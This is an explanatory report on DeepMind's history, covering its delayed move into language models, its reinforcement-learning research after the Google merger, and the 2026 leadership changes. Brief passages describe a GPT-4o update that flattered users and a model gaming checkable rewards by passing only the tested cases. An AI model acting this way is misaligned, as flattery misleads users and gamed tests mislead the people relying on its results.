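The main problem with explaining the delay by DeepMind's belief in RL is that OpenAI began with RL too. OpenAI was training its Dota 2 players in 2018, when it released its first GPT model, and in 2017 it had spent less than a tenth as much as DeepMind. So a belief in RL did not have to crowd out language, and DeepMind could easily have afforded a small team to work on language models based on the transformer. It used transformers in other work, including AlphaStar, where one processed the units on the map. DeepMind also helped develop the other main ingredient of ChatGPT. In June 2017, the month the transformer paper came out, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, showed how to train an agent on people's choices between short clips of its behaviour. OpenAI later applied that method to text.

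### The talks with Google

Mallaby suggests that the negotiations over DeepMind's independence distracted its leaders for about two years, and the timing fits. The founders announced the break with Google at the Aviemore retreat, also in June 2017. OpenAI's first GPT model came out a year later, while Hassabis and Suleyman were trying to save their second term sheet.

The talks, however, occupied a few founders and their lawyers while several hundred researchers carried on working. In those years DeepMind produced AlphaZero, AlphaStar and the first AlphaFold, and the negotiations are unlikely to have distracted Hassabis only from language. DeepMind also changed direction before the talks ended. It trained Gopher in late 2020, when, according to Olson, the negotiations had picked up again, and Google did not call them off until April 2021.

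The founders' wish to separate from Google may have influenced which projects they chose. It gave them reason to prefer work that would bring the laboratory fame of its own, which protein folding did and a better text predictor probably would not have. A useful chatbot would also have tied DeepMind more closely to Google's search business, which the founders did not want while they were arguing for separation. No witness has said that anyone at DeepMind reasoned this way.

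### Google's caution

Google had more to lose than OpenAI from releasing a chatbot. Search advertising earned it about $162 billion in 2022, and OpenAI had no such business to protect. A wrong answer would also have hurt Google more, because people use its search engine to look up facts. According to press reports from December 2022, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because of the risk to its reputation.

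This caution first affected Google's own language researchers. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, had helped build a chatbot at Google that later became LaMDA. Google would not release it, according to press reports, and Shazeer left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Dastin reported that some Alphabet leaders have since described the reluctance to release as a missed opportunity.

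The worry about reputation was reasonable. In February 2023, Google hurried to announce Bard, its reply to ChatGPT, and an advertisement showed the chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. The evidence that Google held back chatbots to protect search revenue is weaker. Google had a clear incentive to do so, but nobody has published a document or first-hand account of a manager doing it.

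It is also unclear whether Google held Sparrow back, since Hassabis was cautious himself. In Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, he argued against moving fast and breaking things, and The Independent reported that a private trial of Sparrow might follow in 2023. In March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* reported his view that developers should use the scientific method to understand such systems before releasing them. He asked Fulterer how many mistakes anyone would tolerate from a chatbot that gives medical advice, and said nobody can test a learning system completely. He would probably have said the same if DeepMind had been independent.

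According to LessWrong's review, OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back, so Google was not the only company waiting. Hassabis told Fulterer that he had not expected ChatGPT to spread as it did, and OpenAI's staff had not expected it either. Without the rumour, ChatGPT might have come out at about the same time as Sparrow's private trial. But that trial would have been open only to a limited group, while OpenAI wanted as many users as it could get.

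### Rivalry with Google Brain

Until 2023 Alphabet had two large AI laboratories that competed for the same researchers, chips and credit. The introduction to a 2023 interview on Techyes describes Google Brain as working more on language models and features for Google's products, and DeepMind as known for games and proteins. Both eventually built large language models with different data and code, so Alphabet paid for much of the work twice.

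The clearest sign of waste is PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that Google's researchers announced in April 2022, a week after the Chinchilla paper appeared. They had trained it on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same computing would have been better spent on a much smaller model:

Computing used: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Best split at 20 tokens per parameter: about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens

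PaLM scored 69.3% on MMLU, about two points more than Chinchilla, but took more than four times as much computation to train. DeepMind must have had at least preliminary Chinchilla results months before it published them. Either the results did not reach the PaLM team in time, or the team was too far along to change course. If both teams had worked in a single laboratory, somebody would probably have raised the results before PaLM's training started.

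It is harder to say whether dividing computing between DeepMind and Google Brain held DeepMind back. Gopher used about 1.6 times as much computing as GPT-3, so DeepMind did not lack chips in 2020. No one has published how Alphabet shared its TPUs between the two laboratories, and The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* criticizes Mallaby's biography for barely mentioning the hardware. The division was also incomplete. DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's chips using JAX, software developed at Google Brain, and Sparrow relied on Google Search.

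Rivalry between DeepMind and Google Brain better explains why they duplicated work than why DeepMind did not release a chatbot. Google Brain had developed the transformer and a chatbot and had close ties to Google's products, but it did not release a chatbot either.

### How much of the delay was Google's fault

DeepMind was late to language models mainly because of its own research programme. It chose to work on StarCraft while OpenAI was training GPT-2, and any owner that allowed free research would have got the same result. The founders had asked for that freedom as a condition of the sale. Google can fairly be blamed for running two laboratories side by side and for the caution that kept LaMDA from the public. Both sides are responsible for the governance talks, which the founders wanted and Google let drag on.

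Reviewers of Mallaby's biography also disagree about who was at fault. *Book review*, published on the blog Millicosm in August 2026, describes the book as blaming Google's size, internal power struggles and aversion to risk. The reviewer rejects this because the same company produced the transformer and the TPU, and considers Hassabis's wide range of bets reasonable but blames him for never persuading the rest of DeepMind and Google to share his vision of AGI. That does not explain the late start well, since Hassabis himself doubted the language approach and a more united staff would have followed him. It is also hard to apply to 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla work had given it a better recipe for training language models than OpenAI had published.

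An independent DeepMind would probably have started just as late, because the founders themselves had doubts about language. It might then have moved faster, since it would have had no search business to protect and, without income from Alphabet, would have needed customers by 2022, much as OpenAI did. Sparrow was its closest thing to a product. The founders had wanted independence partly to escape this kind of commercial pressure.

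## What became of reinforcement-learning research after the 2023 merger

Reinforcement learning stopped being DeepMind's main route to AGI around 2023 and became a stage in training Google's language models. Research on mathematics and on agents continued, usually built around a language model. Several people who wanted machines to learn mainly from their own experience have left, and investors have given one of them, David Silver, more money than Google paid for DeepMind.

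### The Edmonton office

The first cut came three months before the merger, to the office DeepMind had opened in Edmonton, Canada, in 2017. The office was DeepMind's first outside Britain. Richard Sutton led it with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, two other professors at the University of Alberta. In its announcement, DeepMind described Sutton as its first adviser, from 2010. It also hired six researchers who had worked on DeepStack, a program that beat professional poker players.

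In January 2023 DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, its only site outside a Google-managed building. According to an internal memo described in Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office*, engineers and researchers could move to other sites, while support staff in Edmonton and some in Britain would lose their jobs. A week earlier, Pichai had announced 12,000 job cuts across Alphabet, according to The Canadian Press' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind* (2023). DeepMind kept its offices in Montreal and Toronto.

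The closure therefore looks like a saving on property and support staff, but it also reflected priorities. An offer to relocate was of little use to professors with posts in Edmonton, and within days Snyder (2023) reported in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind* that Sutton was leaving the company. *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023) called the threat Google then faced from OpenAI "existential". If DeepMind's managers had expected Sutton's work to help against that threat, they would probably have found the group another building.

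Sutton's group was working on continual learning. Developers freeze a language model's weights after training, so it does not learn from later conversations. In August 2022 Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski published the Alberta Plan, a list of 12 steps towards an agent that never stops learning. One obstacle is that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton and colleagues in Alberta trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then trained it on one new pair after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a far simpler model achieves. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units. *Nature* published the work in 2024, after DeepMind had closed the office.

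In 2023, Sutton joined Keen Technologies, a company founded by the games programmer John Carmack. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. His new company is called Oak Lab.

### Researchers move to Gemini

Two months after the merger, Hassabis told *Wired* that Gemini would combine the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. Google moved researchers directly to this work. The first twenty names on its first Gemini report, in December 2023, include Silver, Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser, who had all worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and Amelia Glaese, who had worked on the Sparrow chatbot.

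The move later affected the laboratory's science teams. A Financial Times analysis of July 2026, summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, found that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors in the previous year. Some went to Gemini and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs. Almost a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs the science work, said that for nine years the strategy had been to pursue "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said, and the laboratory now also builds Gemini systems to help scientists with many problems.

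The AlphaFold team had largely finished its job when DeepMind broke it up. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising". A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The change in DeepMind's later work is better evidence of a new direction than the breakup. DeepMind used to take on one hard problem after another, from Go to StarCraft and protein folding, but Kohli now describes general tools built on one family of models.

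No count of DeepMind's papers by subject over time seems to be available. Sifted reports that, by the search company Zeta Alpha's count, DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, behind only Meta and Google. That figure does not separate out reinforcement-learning papers, and later totals are not comparable because researchers from DeepMind and Google Brain have published under one name since the merger.

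Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed AI preprints in a 2020 study, *A narrowing of AI research?*, and found that work involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic work and had more influence. Companies specialised in deep learning that needs large amounts of data and computing. This fits what happened after the merger, but it does not show that ownership causes the narrowing, because companies may hire people who already work on those topics. Deep RL also needs a lot of computing, so by this measure AlphaGo was part of the narrowing too.

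### Limits on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and several rounds of approval. Former staff said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that managers had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research while balancing its competitive interests.

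DeepMind's new research restrictions might stop papers like Chinchilla (2022), which gave every competitor a better method for training language models. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that the company would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. That seems too pessimistic about scientific releases, since in June 2025 DeepMind opened AlphaGenome, a program that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, to researchers for non-commercial use.

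The decline in published technical detail is easier to see in work close to Google's products. In a 2024 paper, DeepMind's researchers described the design of the first version of Genie, a program that generates playable worlds, and reported its size as 11 billion parameters. Google DeepMind announced the third version in August 2025 in a web article, without giving its design or size. It published no full account of the language model that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, but in November 2025 it published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaProof, the more specialised system from the year before the contest.

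### Training a language model with human ratings

A game has a score, but a conversation does not. To use RL on a chatbot, developers first had to make a reward, and they started with people's opinions, as DeepMind did with Sparrow. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model learns to predict text from the internet, books and code.
2. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
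3. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second network called the reward model learns to give each answer a number, with higher numbers for answers people prefer.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 3, the reward model's numbers must predict the choices. If it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

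P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With scores of 2 and 1, the prediction is 73%. If the person picks B, training moves the two scores closer together. In step 4, developers also subtract a penalty when the chatbot's answers differ too much from those it gave before, because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of answer people have rated.

Google described these stages in its first Gemini report, and OpenAI had used nearly the same ones for ChatGPT. They made chatbots polite and useful, but a model trained this way learns to give answers its raters prefer, and raters are sometimes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

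### Training with answers a computer can check

A computer can grade answers to some questions without human judgment. It can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, or run a program the model has written against a set of tests. The model can then try millions of problems and receive a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

Q-learning, which DeepMind used for Atari, estimates the value of every action, but a language model can write far too many different answers for that. Developers instead adjust the probabilities of the answers directly, as DeepMind did when AlphaGo's first network played earlier versions of itself. In its simplest form the rule is:

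Change in weights = α × average of [(R − average R) × ∇ log p(answer)]

R is the reward for one attempt, α is the step size, and ∇ log p(answer) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes that answer more likely. Answers that do better than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 in one of two ways. A quarter of the time it works in steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408) and gets the right answer. The rest of the time it answers immediately and gets it wrong. Eight attempts give two right answers and six wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it.

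Suppose the model stores one number for each of the two habits, a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, and α is 1. A right attempt then raises the number for working in steps by 0.75 × 0.75, and a wrong attempt raises it by 0.25 × 0.25. The second factor in each product comes from the slope of the softmax.

(2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875

The number for answering at once falls by the same amount, so the gap between the two numbers shifts by 0.375. This multiplies the odds of working in steps by about 1.45 and raises its probability from 25% to 33%. If later batches match the new probabilities, two more rounds raise the probability to 43% and then 55%.

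The reward in this example covers only the final answer, yet the model learns to show its working. DeepSeek reported the same effect at large scale in January 2025. After training one model to predict text, it trained the model further almost entirely with checkable rewards. The model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its reasoning grew much longer. Silver and colleagues had predicted this kind of side effect in *Reward is enough*.

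If all eight attempts had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would not have changed. This is why the model has to learn from text first.

Checkable rewards can also mislead, because a program that handles only the tested cases earns the same reward as one that works in general. Most of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether an essay is persuasive, has no test.

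### What Google discloses about Gemini's training

Google released its first model of this kind, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, in December 2024, three months after OpenAI's o1. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 confirms that RL had become central. The model learned through RL to use extra computing to reason before it answers, and it can run its network tens of thousands of times as it does so. According to the report, Google had also added rewards that a computer can verify and rewards from models that judge answers, and had trained Gemini on tasks with several steps and outside tools.

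They credited these changes, along with better data and more computing, for a rise of more than 110 Elo points over Gemini 1.5 on a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. A 110-point lead means people prefer the newer model about 65% of the time. They did not separate RL's contribution from the rest or disclose how much of Gemini's computing went to RL, which would be the best single measure of how important RL had become. By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI, a competitor, said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing on RL for its Grok 4 model as on text prediction.

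For a laboratory that had led the field in RL, being three months behind was a poor result, and no one has fully explained it. DeepMind had most of what it needed, as it showed with AlphaProof two months before o1 appeared. Its lead in games gave it no lasting advantage in coding, which suits this training well because a computer can run the tests. Three engineers told Fortune that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in 2026 because the company had not prioritized coding.

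### AlphaProof and the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof is the closest successor to AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It treats proving as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and a move is the next step of the proof. The program loses one point for each step, so shorter proofs score better. When a proof splits into parts, the position is scored by its hardest part, because every part must be proved. As in AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and a tree search looks ahead.

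Go programs can train by playing against themselves, but a theorem prover needs problems to practice on, and few existed in Lean. DeepMind used a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations were wrong, but they were still useful for practice because each was a precise statement that the program could try to prove or disprove. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problem and trained on those, sometimes for days.

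At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry, solved a fourth. The next year, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini called Deep Think.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
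| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Medal standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold, exactly at the threshold |
| Form of the answers | Computer-checked code for AlphaProof's problems, which experts had translated by hand | Ordinary prose, which the contest's own graders marked |
| Time | From under a minute to three days a problem | Within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions |

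Google said it had trained Deep Think with new RL techniques on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, so the 2025 result partly continued the earlier work. But the result also showed how quickly a general model could catch up with a specialised one. An experimental OpenAI language model also scored 35 points at that Olympiad. AlphaProof still has the advantage that nobody has to read its proofs to know they are correct, which matters more as AI systems produce more mathematics than people can check.

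### Agents in generated worlds

DeepMind also kept working on agents that act in three-dimensional games, but at first it moved away from RL for these agents. SIMA, presented in March 2024, learned by imitating people who played nine commercial games while following spoken or written instructions. Its input was the screen image, and it controlled a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it on about 600 short skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder. A version trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the remaining game as a version trained only on that game.

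SIMA 2, from November 2025, is built around a Gemini model. It roughly doubled the first SIMA's 31% completion rate on the more complex tasks, where people completed 71%. It also returned to learning by trial and error. After learning from people, it practises in new games on tasks that Gemini sets. A separate model scores the attempts, and the better ones become training data for the next version.

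DeepMind's Genie is meant to give agents many environments in which to learn by practice. It learned from video to predict the next frame given a player's actions, so a user can describe a world and then move around in it. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind has placed SIMA agents in its worlds and given them goals. In January 2026 Google opened a version to paying subscribers in the United States, with each session limited to a minute.

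In 2016, Yann LeCun used predicting the next frames of a video as his example of the bulk of the cake. DeepMind now uses it to make environments in which agents can earn rewards, so one system combines the two sides of that argument. A few minutes is still very short for an agent meant to learn over months or years. Sutton thinks learning from generated data is "a big mistake". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, argue that the real world is far more complicated than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting itself against the world. This objection applies less to a robot that practises in Genie before it is used in the real world than to one that learns only in Genie. DeepMind has not yet shown that skills learned in Genie's worlds carry over reliably to real machines.

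### Ineffable Intelligence and other new laboratories

David Silver had advised DeepMind from 2010, worked there full time from 2013 and led its RL research. He left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company incorporated two months earlier. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion that April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round. If the valuation includes the new money, investors received about 22% of the company. The same share of DeepMind would have cost about $143 million at the price Google is thought to have paid in 2014.

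Like most of the other recent start-ups that Kahn calls "neolabs", Ineffable wants to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is unusual in relying on RL to do so. In *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, Adshead (2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer that plans to build "superlearners". The plan follows *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Silver wrote with Sutton while still at Google.

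Silver does not seem to have criticised Google publicly when he left. A person familiar with his thinking told reporters in January that he wanted to return to the hardest problems in AI and thought superintelligence was the greatest of them. Money does not appear to have been the main attraction, since he has pledged to give all proceeds from his shares to charity.

Four of the six colleagues Ineffable has named as co-founders came from Google DeepMind. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked on AlphaStar. Oh, who will run RL at Ineffable, was the lead author of an October 2025 paper in *Nature* that shows basic RL research had continued at Google DeepMind. Oh, Silver and colleagues let a program find its own learning rule. Many agents learned in many different environments while another network adjusted their learning rule to increase the reward they collected.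 The resulting rule outperformed the hand-designed methods, including MuZero, across the 57 Atari games and also worked on games it had not encountered. At least two of the people who led that work left Google within a year.

Other DeepMind researchers had left earlier. Antonoglou and Misha Laskin, who had worked on reward models for Gemini, founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company raised $2 billion in October 2025. It trains language models first and then applies RL, which is the order Silver wants to change.

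Silver's new company, Ineffable, still depends partly on Google. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Ineffable had chosen Google's cloud service to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Google therefore earns money from Silver's RL research although it no longer employs him. It will not own the results if the research succeeds, though it will not have paid for the failures along the way.

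### Abandoned, or successful in another form?

Training agents from scratch in one game after another stopped being DeepMind's main work, but Google was not the main reason. OpenAI, which Google did not own, made much the same change, disbanding its robotics team in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and moving its effort to language. Both laboratories turned to the research that was producing results. The merger determined how far and how fast DeepMind changed course, because it gave hundreds of RL researchers an urgent product to work on and made their experiments compete with Gemini for chips.

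The change was a success by the founders' definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An independent developer connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to *Pokémon Blue*, and the model finished the game. *Pokémon Blue* requires the kind of long-range planning that the Atari program failed at in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Gemini had help from software that described the map, and even its faster run took more than 400 hours, compared with a few dozen for a person. But Google had not trained a special network for the game, a step the Atari researchers had hoped eventually to make unnecessary.

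RL contributed to that success as a second stage of training. The first stage, training on text, supplied the general knowledge that the founders had expected an agent to gain from its own experience.

Google has not built the agent that Sutton's Edmonton group was working towards, which would keep learning after its release. Gemini's weights do not change as people use it, and Google has good reasons to keep them fixed when it has hundreds of millions of users. Engineers can test a fixed model before they release it, but a model that learned from every conversation could pick up errors, private information or bad behaviour from any of them. An independent laboratory with few customers can accept that risk more easily, so this is the part of DeepMind's original programme that Google's ownership most plausibly held back. Whether that was a serious mistake depends on whether Ineffable or Oak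 Lab can make such an agent work, and their methods have not yet produced anything as general as a language model.

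## How control moved from London to California

The merger that shifted DeepMind's researchers towards work on Gemini also put Demis Hassabis in charge of most of Google's AI work. For about two years, Google kept adding teams to the unit he ran from London. From 2025 the main decisions about Gemini moved to Koray Kavukcuoglu, at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running the unit.

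### The merger of April 2023

Pichai announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind five months after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that the combined groups would "significantly accelerate our progress", according to *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit and Jeff Dean its chief scientist.

In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and "to simplify the way we make decisions". He chose Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep-learning team and worked on the Atari program, to lead a new Scientific Board that would oversee the unit's research. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had been running Google Brain, would join a research leadership team under Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu was already directing much of the research of both former laboratories three years before he formally took over.

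On the podcast *20VC* in April 2026, Hassabis said that much of the work of the merger was "assembling together all the ingredients we already had". *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup* lists computing power among the things Google combined and says the laboratory took on a start-up's focus and pace. The merger also ended the duplicated work on language models.

At first, Hassabis did not control how Google used the models. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. The Information reported that Hassabis told a staff meeting in early March that his unit built the underlying technology but others at Google released it to users. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that Hassabis demanded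 more control after this episode and won it.

Google's later reorganisations support that account. The dates below come mainly from 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Date | Change | Who took charge |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google Brain merged with DeepMind | Hassabis |
| April 2024 | More of Google's model-building teams joined the unit | Hassabis |
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joined | Hassabis |
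| January 2025 | The teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, the tools that outside developers use, joined | Hassabis |
| Mid-2025 | Google created the post of chief AI architect, to build Gemini into its products | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai |
| August 2026 | Hassabis became chair, and several nontechnical teams left for Google's corporate management | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai |

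Each addition up to January 2025 gave London more authority and more commercial work. Pichai said moving the app team would "improve feedback loops" and get new models into the app quickly, according to Slashdot's *Google Shifts Gemini App Team To DeepMind*. In 2014, DeepMind's founders had asked Google for a laboratory that did not deal with products. Ten years later Hassabis, one of those founders, was running a consumer chatbot, apparently at his own request. Before AI Studio changed hands, he and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, disagreed over how fast product features were coming, according to 凤凰网, which cites The Information.

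### Gemini 3 takes the lead

The best evidence that the merger worked is Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. It outperformed every rival, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report that draws on three current DeepMind employees and one former one. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that his firm had briefly ranked Google's model as the smartest in the world.

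Hassabis said in early 2026 that the unit had taken 12 to 18 months to settle on its way of working, in which DeepMind builds the engine and the rest of Google fits it into products. 肖 (2026) recalls in *谷歌AI人事动荡* that Hassabis repeatedly stressed speed, focus and minimal infighting.

The merger probably helped, because two laboratories training separate flagship models would have split Google's computers between them. But its effect is hard to separate from that of Google's spending on computers, which also rose steeply in those years. After a short lead, Google fell behind again when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models.

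### The missed deadlines of 2026

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing in early August. Meanwhile, Google released several Flash models, its smaller and cheaper class. Hill-Smith told Nolan that the best of these, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

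Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on coding. One of them traced it to the summer of 2025, saying Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on models that write software and carry out long tasks. Google accepted that it needed to improve in these areas and said its teams were focused on them.

Only one engineer made the point about search, but other reporting fits it. Cai interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters investigation from August 2026. Two of them said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for coding. Google earns most of its money from search, so it has an obvious reason to rank search near the top when chips are short. Four of Cai's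 sources also said that Google's bureaucracy made it slower than its rivals to release models.

Coding tools had become one of the most lucrative uses of AI, and Google missed that market while defending the one it already had. This was a commercial misjudgement as much as a case of commerce crowding out science, and an independent DeepMind might have made it too. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Hassabis considers other research, such as world models, more important to his long-term goal than catching up in coding. Shipper is an outsider, but his opinion, quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, matches the research Hassabis has talked about most.

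Google's business did not suffer in the meantime. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google's July results showed revenue up 24%, to $120 billion, and cloud revenue up 82%, although heavy spending pushed free cash flow below zero. Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well in AI without the best model because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to win on the model itself. Google can therefore tolerate being second for a while, which makes it an awkward owner for a laboratory whose founders wanted to reach AGI first.

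### Brin's influence and the departures

Sergey Brin, who holds no executive post but controls Alphabet together with Page, did not want Google to be second. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic previewed its powerful Mythos model, he told hundreds of employees at a meeting that the laboratory had to move faster. One of Cai's sources said Brin had used his standing to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. Asked in June how he shared the work with Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, Brin talked about Kavukcuoglu. "I poke and prod him and the team", he said, and admitted that this was sometimes disruptive.

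Also in June, Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had been one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI. He had returned to Google from Character.AI in 2024, in a deal that press reports valued at $2.7 billion. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

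Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a great deal of money, and because they wanted shares in companies that were about to go public. Others were frustrated at being behind, or worn out, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Some had quit over the Pentagon agreement. Google said that people in the industry move regularly, and it paid large retention bonuses to some staff. The appeal of shares was the hardest for Google to counter, because it could match a salary but could not offer stock that might multiply in value on the day of a listing, as staff at Anthropic or OpenAI could hope for.

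### The changes of 5 August

On 5 August 2026 Pichai told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while still leading Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu would run the unit as a senior vice president and report to Pichai. His job covers the Gemini models, longer-term research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Google did not appoint a new chief executive of Google DeepMind.

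Dean's departure became public within minutes. He left with Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical leaders. Shazeer had already left, so Kavukcuoglu was the only Gemini co-lead still at Google. A spokesperson said the two announcements were unconnected. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day.

The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting for the whole unit. According to three of Cai's sources, they said daily work would not change. Two of the sources said the pair also announced that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure. Most of the staff had learned of the change of leader from the news.

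### Whether Hassabis was pushed

According to Google, Hassabis wanted the new job. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that the move had been at least a year in the making, that nobody had forced him out, and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Albergotti, who had interviewed Hassabis in June, also noticed that he seemed uninterested in Google's AI products. The Information said the news did not mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had really been running the laboratory day to day. In messages to staff, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role, and Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

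The engineers who spoke to Nolan cared less about Hassabis's wishes than about the laboratory. They said losing its chief executive without a replacement meant Google was partly absorbing it. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said many colleagues were upset at losing some of their separation from Alphabet. Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

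Both accounts describe the same handover of duties but differ over who started it. The dates suggest that Hassabis did. Two of Cai's sources said he passed the management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after getting the project going in 2023, which was well before Pichai promoted Kavukcuoglu. Employees also told Nolan that they seldom saw him, and one had never seen him walk around the part of the office where people work on Gemini. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Hassabis seems to have wanted a say in how Google released its AI, which he got in 2024, but to have had little interest in managing a product race.

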